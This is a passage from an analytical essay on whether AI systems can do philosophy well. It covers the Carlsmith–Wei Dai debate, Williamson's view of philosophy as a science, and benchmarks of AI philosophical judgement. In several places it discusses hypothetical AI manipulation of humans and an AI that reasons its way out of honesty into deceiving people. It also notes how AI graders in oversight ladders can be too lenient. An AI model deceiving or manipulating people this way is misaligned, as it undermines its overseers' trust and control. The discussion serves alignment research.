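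An AI has to be able to do this kind of philosophy and disposed to do it rather than some other kind. Carlsmith expects the ability to arrive by default, since an AI that is better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too. He sees disposition as the main challenge, because the AI will know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case but may not care.

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on answering questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory correctly. But he denies that people must answer them now, or even know what answering them would look like. He thinks people have always had to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path. In his view, they should build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and use them to strengthen the rest of civilisation, including its philosophy.

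He gives several reasons why this may be enough:

- The most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, escaping or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong without sophisticated philosophy.
- An AI's concepts don't have to be perfect. Some writers on alignment worried that an AI told to maximise paperclips would end up making strange objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure an AI actually puts on it, and that an AI can be honest without trying to be as honest as possible.
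- Many philosophical mistakes don't matter much. If you value life and can't decide whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, whatever makes it a doubtful case may also make it less valuable to you. People get more serious questions wrong all the time, and the mistake is only catastrophic if it puts them permanently on the wrong path.

### The exception for manipulation

Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation, and he reaches it in steps:

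1. People care, on reflection, about whether others are manipulating them. If AIs systematically manipulated humanity, that could be as bad as any other existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody has a good account of what manipulation is. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric might or might not.
3. Advanced AIs will be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. Even an AI that sincerely wants to avoid manipulating anyone will constantly face cases unlike any in human experience.
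4. It often can't ask people what to do. They may not understand the situation, or there may not be time. Or the AI may foresee that they will say yes if it puts the question one way and no if it puts it another way, so that in choosing the wording it chooses the answer.
5. So even fairly basic safety requires AIs that can extend the idea of manipulation as humans would want, and that actually do so, in cases humans can't follow.

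The last reason in step 4 is very close to the objection Wei Dai made to Shah in 2019. Carlsmith also explains why AIs need to handle manipulation well from the start. People can postpone most delicate questions, such as how to govern space colonisation, until trustworthy AIs can help, but those AIs will be in a position to manipulate the people they help.

To teach AIs human-like philosophy, Carlsmith suggests training them on excellent examples, especially of people applying a principle to a new case in real life. He also wants experts to evaluate the AIs' reasoning, with help from scalable oversight (methods for judging AI work that is too hard for people to judge unaided). He proposes that researchers let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and observe the results. He admits that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other work that lacks quick experimental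 checks. Forecasters, for example, can practise on short-term predictions and see how they turn out, but nobody gets that kind of feedback in ethics.

### Wei Dai's five objections

Wei Dai welcomed the attention to the subject but thought that Carlsmith had understated the difficulties. He raised five:

1. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and nothing trustworthy lies behind it. If AIs overtake humans in most areas but remain bad at philosophy, it may be too late to stop.
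2. Human judgements aren't a safe target for a superhuman AI that is trying hard to win approval.
3. Scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far and seems to face special problems in philosophy.
4. An AI may seem philosophically competent without having learned everything important about how humans do philosophy.
5. Much of human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers disagree so much. Developers can impose one tradition on everyone, have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, or compromise, and he finds none of these acceptable.

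He thinks much of this trouble comes from not having a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is. Later he noticed a slim chance of avoiding the first problem, if the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy and that this is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this insight by default too, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach.

Carlsmith had partly anticipated the fifth objection. He compares the question "whose philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and deliberately leaves both open. This is a fair way to divide up the work, but it doesn't give developers an answer. People also disagree about philosophical method. Carlsmith describes how philosophers typically adjust their principles and intuitions until the two fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium. One of his readers thought it could be a mistake to build this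 method into AIs, and cited several philosophers who reject it.

Carlsmith's argument that AIs will become good at philosophy by default is weaker than it sounds. An AI that is better than humans at everything is better at philosophy by definition. However, Wei Dai is worried about AIs that are better than humans at almost everything else but not at philosophy. Carlsmith grants that the timing may matter, so the two mainly disagree about how long AIs' philosophical ability will lag dangerously behind their other abilities.

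None of Wei Dai's five objections addresses the claim that the worst behaviour is easy to recognise. Carlsmith himself raises a better objection in a footnote, where he says that an AI that starts out committed to honesty might decide on reflection that honesty is misguided or that something else matters more, and begin to deceive people. Humans would recognise this as wrong, but the AI's own philosophy would have led it to deceive them. Carlsmith can reply that developers should train AIs not to act on such conclusions, though Wei Dai thinks this may conflict with making them good philosophers.

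Dai and Carlsmith come closest to agreeing about manipulation. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending people against it may require solving metaphilosophy. Carlsmith hopes it will be enough for an AI to absorb human practice well enough to extend it. Most people need no theory of manipulation to learn not to manipulate their friends. But Carlsmith himself says these AIs will face situations very different from the ones in which people learned this. His plan to postpone other questions also relies on AIs that don't manipulate their users, so this exception puts much of the plan at risk.

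### Whether philosophy is just another science

Wei Dai's argument would lose much of its force if philosophy weren't unusual. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, has long argued that it isn't. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, summarises his position. He considers philosophy a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, so theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, not through a few visionaries.

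The post's author infers that if AI can automate the other sciences, it can automate philosophy too. If the methods of philosophy and the other sciences overlap, an AI that can do one should be able to do the other. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of an AI can work on different parts of a problem at once. The author still thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but isn't confident about it.

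Wei Dai replied that if philosophy is just another science, it's unclear why we understand it so much less well. Science and mathematics both have partial formalisations, he said, while philosophy has "nothing even remotely like them". His examples are logic and set theory for mathematics, and for science Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions using a universal prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. He admits that these formalisations are far from perfect, but takes them as evidence that people understand science and mathematics much better than they understand philosophy. He thinks this understanding helps both humans and AIs make progress in those fields.

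This is a good challenge, but formalisation can't be the whole explanation. Newton did physics without Solomonoff induction, and historians' lack of a formal theory of historical reasoning doesn't show that AI can't do history. Formal logic helps directly in mathematics because it lets a computer check a proof. In the natural sciences, experiments do most of the checking. Philosophy's lack of formalisation may therefore matter less than its lack of a way to check answers. Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful about AI philosophy in the guest post *Can AI do philosophy?*, but still thinks the biggest difficulty is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable.

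Newcomb's problem, which came up in the comments on the post, is an example. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone, and you can also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. People who take only the closed box usually leave with much more money. Those who would take both accept this, but they point out that the money is in place before they choose, so taking both always gets them an extra thousand. No experiment would settle the dispute, because the two sides agree on what would happen.

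### What Williamson's view implies about AI

Williamson (2025) does not discuss AI, but he argues in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* that philosophical thinking uses the same mental abilities as other human thinking. Extra mental machinery uses resources, so evolution is unlikely to have produced a faculty that is useful only for philosophy.

He used to demonstrate this in lectures. He would tell the audience that he wasn't using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster. Later he would reveal that he had never given one. The audience had believed, correctly and with good reason, that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation, but they hadn't known it, because they had relied on his lie. This was a real case like Gettier's, and they could judge it with the same ability they would use to judge an imaginary one.

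If Williamson is right, an AI with the full range of ordinary human thinking could do philosophy about as well as humans do. The inference in the LessWrong post is slightly different and needs an extra premise, that AIs will do science by using the same general abilities as people. An AI might instead automate much of science in ways that humans don't, for example by trying millions of possibilities and keeping those that pass a test. Such an AI wouldn't need the everyday judgement that Williamson's audience used.

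Williamson thinks people find philosophical thought hard to understand because they find all human thought hard to understand, which may answer Wei Dai's question about why philosophy lags behind. He also shows how philosophers might make progress without experiments. Scientists have always had some unreliable data, and they protect themselves by preferring simple theories to complicated ones that fit every observation, including the mistaken ones. Philosophers can treat their intuitions the same way. *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), a talk critical of Williamson, notes that he also recommends building formal models where possible and testing their predictions.

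But one of Williamson's own examples shows how hard this is. Nearly everyone thinks the sentence "If there were a largest prime, it would make no difference to mathematics" is false. On the theory Williamson favours, it is true, because any such "if" sentence about an impossible situation is true. Many able philosophers reject the theory for this reason. Williamson thinks a mental shortcut has misled them, one that works well in ordinary cases and may be common to all humans. If so, an AI trained on human writing could easily pick up the same shortcut, and its agreement with humans would be no evidence that either was right. Williamson would appeal to simplicity, but he reports that some people who study meaning in language reject simplicity as a standard altogether.

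So Williamson gives some reason to expect that AIs will become capable of philosophy, but little reason to expect that people will be able to tell when AIs are doing it well. Some philosophers would reject the comparison with science. According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), philosophy is much more like literature, and it matters who has the ideas and how that person expresses them. On this view, handing philosophy to AI would miss the point of it. But an AI that has to decide what counts as manipulation still needs an answer, whether or not the answer has a distinctive voice.

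### The objection that the project is too broad

Someone could agree with Wei Dai about all of this and still doubt that anyone can usefully work on metaphilosophy. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept "hopelessly broad", arguing that you end up doing metaphilosophy whenever you think hard enough about any problem. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* is open to this objection because it suggests that philosophy may be fully general.

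In 2026 another critic on LessWrong made the objection more sharply, accepting metaphilosophy in itself but arguing that its scope had to be "dramatically narrower" than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth for everything. Otherwise, the critic warned, people could set themselves an impossible task and then use their failure to justify policies with large downsides, such as pausing AI. The critic thought moral disagreements would probably persist anyway, and so preferred to combine some philosophy with politics and bargains between people who hold different values. The critic guessed that, if alignment goes well, securing 80 to 90 percent of the future's possible value this way would be far easier than securing all of it.

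Another participant, who also had reservations about Wei Dai's approach, replied that narrowing the project too early would force people back into the strategies they wanted an alternative to. The participant argued that the reason to study metaphilosophy is that people may be judging their existing plans by badly mistaken standards, and an estimate like 80 to 90 percent depends on those same standards. The participant wanted somebody, not everyone, to work on the problem as part of a wider range of efforts. The critic accepted that and suggested that Forethought was already doing some of this work, but the other participant didn't think Forethought's work was what Wei Dai meant by metaphilosophy.

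The critic is right that a project needs a first step that someone can finish, but Wei Dai has also described aims more modest than solving everything at once, such as finding out what philosophical problems have in common or developing explicit methods for some of them. An account of manipulation would be a natural place to start, since Carlsmith thinks AIs will need to get manipulation right early. It would be much narrower than a theory of all philosophy, though it might still have to explain what makes an argument good rather than merely persuasive.

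## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

When Rohin Shah and Wei Dai argued in 2019 about whether AI could help with hard philosophical problems, no AI was good enough to try. Today's models are good enough, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do. The results bear on whether AI's philosophical skill lags behind its technical skill, whether anyone can judge philosophy that is better than their own, and whether good reasoners would end up agreeing.

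### Whether AI's philosophy lags behind its mathematics

Wei Dai expects AI to improve at philosophy much more slowly than at work that people can check. Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of philosophy by default. If Williamson is right that philosophy is one science among others, there is no special reason to expect AI to lag in it.

Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve when answers are checkable. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reports that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he was more bullish than most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), its models proved the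 local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18. By the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which nobody can do for a philosophical argument.

AI has done much worse at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, four to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements one-on-one and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher.

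Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and none of the others clearly beat chance. Sarah Wang tested three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the results don't show that models are getting worse.

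The models failed partly because, when both proposals answered the same question, they focused on how well each one answered it, which the instructions had told them not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where random guessing would average nine. Developers might be able to train this habit away.

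The human standard is shaky too. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. They initially had about six minutes for each proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers could at least talk to each other afterwards.

All this is only a proxy for philosophy, because the proposals describe experiments that somebody could eventually run, whereas many philosophical questions have no such test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is a similar proxy. AI agents read the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with what those fields published in 2026. The agents fell well short, more because they failed to find the concrete approaches researchers took than because they missed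 the general directions. But an agent with better judgement than the whole field would also score badly on this test.

Few researchers have tested philosophical reasoning directly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest attempt, with an index that combines three benchmarks. The largest, which makes up 60% of the score, has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts have rated these arguments, and a model does well if its ratings track theirs. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that an objection to it is good, especially if they can see what the objection is replying to.

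*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives an example. Many philosophers think that facts alone can't tell you what anyone ought to do. Someone tries to refute this with two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad reply, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and three experts gave it almost no marks. Another critic replies that the "ought" comes in with the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this reply nearly full marks. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the strength of the first reply at 0.9 out of 1.

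By August 2026 the best model, Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index. Guessing would score 0, and Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, as Wei Dai's critics would expect, and the team loosely expects models to start reaching the ceiling on the argument ratings in about a year. The index also includes 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, and Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Models are therefore close to a perfect score on the questions with definite answers but still well short of the ceiling on the part that depends on judging arguments, as Wei Dai would expect.

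One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the score largely measures agreement with her. In the dataset's first version, models wrote many of the weak arguments, while the long arguments written by the team were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues admit that a model could score well just by recognising the style.

Producing good philosophy is a different skill from rating it. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), models defined 20 concepts by the method philosophers used after Gettier. For fifty rounds, one model looked for a counterexample and another repaired the definition. The first definition of "friend", for example, was "A person you like who also likes you". The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but they stopped becoming more accurate after the second round, as models often just added exceptions. The share of valid counterexamples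 fell from 48% to 9%. Another model did this scoring, some of the players were already old models, and no humans played the game for comparison. Even so, the models did not show the long-term improvement that philosophers achieve in their definitions.

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. This is only an impression, but that level is far below what models now do in mathematics.

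If models reach the ceiling on the argument ratings in 2027 and start producing new arguments that philosophers consider important, Wei Dai should conclude that the lag is short. If the scores flatten while models keep proving theorems, his critics should worry. Even a short lag could do harm if people hand over large decisions in the meantime.

### Whether anyone can judge philosophy better than their own

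Wei Dai doubts that people who haven't solved metaphilosophy could tell whether an AI was doing good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they could, because recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. You don't have to be as good as Derek Parfit to see that Parfit is very good. If this is true at every level, developers can build a ladder:

1. Philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like.
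2. Developers use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

Adelstein sees two ways this could fail. At some level, the ability to recognise better philosophy may run out, though an abrupt stop would surprise him a bit. Or greater philosophical skill may not lead to truth. Perhaps the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers, in which case the ladder could lead to either.

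Drucker and Mahowald found evidence that AI graders may also be too lenient. They and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had produced. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. The model accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 108 cases where it and a person disagreed. For example, it accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five people said that make-believe without rules isn't a game. If developers trained the next model on grades like these, they would reward it for arguments that most philosophers reject, and that model would then become the grader.

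Tests like the Conceptual Reasoning Index could miss this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the argument-rating results as a correlation between the model's ratings and the experts'. That correlation doesn't change if the model raises every rating by the same amount.

Some evidence also supports the ladder. Cooper and colleagues showed one model the experts' rubric and three rated arguments against a position, then asked it to rate a new argument by another model. Its ratings were fairly accurate, but accuracy here means closeness to what human experts would say, so the result supports only the lowest rung, where people can still check.

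On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse told Adelstein he was sceptical that having AIs evaluate their successors would work as well as the plan needs. They discussed whether people could even tell if an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and how people might lock in something mediocre by selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to them. The ladder's rule about grading skill rather than agreement should prevent this, but Adelstein allows graders to treat a sufficiently wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning, and a grader might mistake a moral discovery for such an answer.

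Adelstein thinks the most promising plan is arguably one from the researcher Carl Shulman, which takes the ways of reasoning that work best on checkable questions and applies them to uncheckable ones:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another prefers simple general principles.
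2. They test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the AIs that did best, and trust the answers. They could also combine the views of several of the best AIs, so that no single one's quirks decide everything.

This argument fails if good reasoning about physics differs from good reasoning about ethics. It also fails if ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions, because no physics test would detect whether an AI has them. Adelstein replies that superintelligent AIs may at least lack some common human biases, such as our trouble grasping very large numbers.

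Another danger is that two AIs could do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which case the test would give no reason to prefer either.

Results from current models give little reason for confidence that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best at general tasks, but Baig and colleagues found them near chance at judging research proposals. Opus 5 also has the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, ahead of Fable 5, which did best on *TASTE*. That reversal is weak evidence because the margins of error on *TASTE* are wide, but it's a reason not to assume that judgement is a single skill where answers can't be checked.

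Adelstein gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could, in principle, build AIs that get important moral questions right. This estimate doesn't cover when that might happen, whether anyone will do it, or whether either plan would work, so someone could accept it and still agree with Wei Dai about almost everything. Adelstein also thinks AIs would likely come closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they didn't reach them. But if AIs became only somewhat better than the best human philosophers, he expects that we would probably still lose most of the future's expected value.

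Researchers could test the ladder now, at levels where human experts can still check the results. They could have a weak model grade a stronger one's arguments, train the stronger one on those grades, repeat this several times, and show the arguments to experts only at the end. Wei Dai would have less reason to doubt the ladder if the experts' ratings rose along with the models' grades. If only the models' grades rose, the ladder's supporters would have to explain why it should work better at higher levels.

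### Whether good reasoners would converge

Adelstein also suggests training several AIs separately and trusting them where they agree, because reasoners who are finding the truth should converge. The commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* who wanted to compare models of philosophical reasoning relied on the same idea. The commenter was optimistic, in a "possibly motivated" way, that this would yield something good fairly early, and thought people could gain confidence in it if the models kept agreeing as they improved. Wei Dai worried about kinds of problem that nobody had thought to test.

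For example, Newcomb's problem first appeared in print in 1969, so a test of philosophical reasoning from 1960 would have contained nothing like it. Models could have passed that test in perfect agreement and still done very badly on the index's decision theory questions, which are about agents that face accurate predictors or near copies of themselves.

Even on familiar problems, agreement among models is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five models has a 70% chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent and all five agree, they have a 98.6% chance of being right.

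Now suppose that the models learned from the same writing and all picked up a mistake from it on one question in five. On the other questions, each model is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. All five are right together on about 41% of questions (0.8 × 0.875⁵) and wrong together on about 20%. When they agree, they are therefore right only about 67% of the time, slightly less than the 70% for a single model. Adding more models would make agreement even less reassuring, because independent errors would make unanimous right answers rarer, while the shared mistakes would remain unanimous.

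These numbers are invented, but models do share mistakes. On *TASTE*, models commonly paid too much attention to the question. When Baig and colleagues removed it, models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Comparison with human judgement exposed this mistake because the humans didn't make it, but it would not expose a mistake that models had learned from humans, like the mental shortcut that Williamson thinks misleads nearly everyone about impossible situations.

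A single model doesn't always settle on an answer either. In the chains where Opus 4.5 played against itself, Drucker and Mahowald tracked which conditions each definition contained. The condition that an expert must understand principles, not just know a lot, came and went about four times in a chain of ten rounds. If philosophy is like a general Turing machine, it solves a problem when the answer stops changing, and the definition of an expert was still changing. The definition of forgiving was steadier, and almost every chain included giving up resentment.

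The third part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think two claims are more likely to be true together than either is alone. The best models still score well below perfect. Even perfect consistency would not be enough for a model to do philosophy well. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, careful reflection might only make beliefs fit together better, so a reasoner who started with mistaken beliefs could keep them.

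Agreement between the models would be better evidence if they had learned from different material. Developers could train one only on writing from before 1963 and see whether it came to reject the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, though there may not be enough such writing to train a capable model. Wei Dai would have less reason to fear a shared blind spot if models with very different training kept reaching the same conclusions, including some that most of their training data contradicted. If their conclusions diverged as they became more capable, Adelstein would have less reason to expect that a skilled enough reasoner can see which moral theories are true, as someone who knows enough biology can see that evolution is true.
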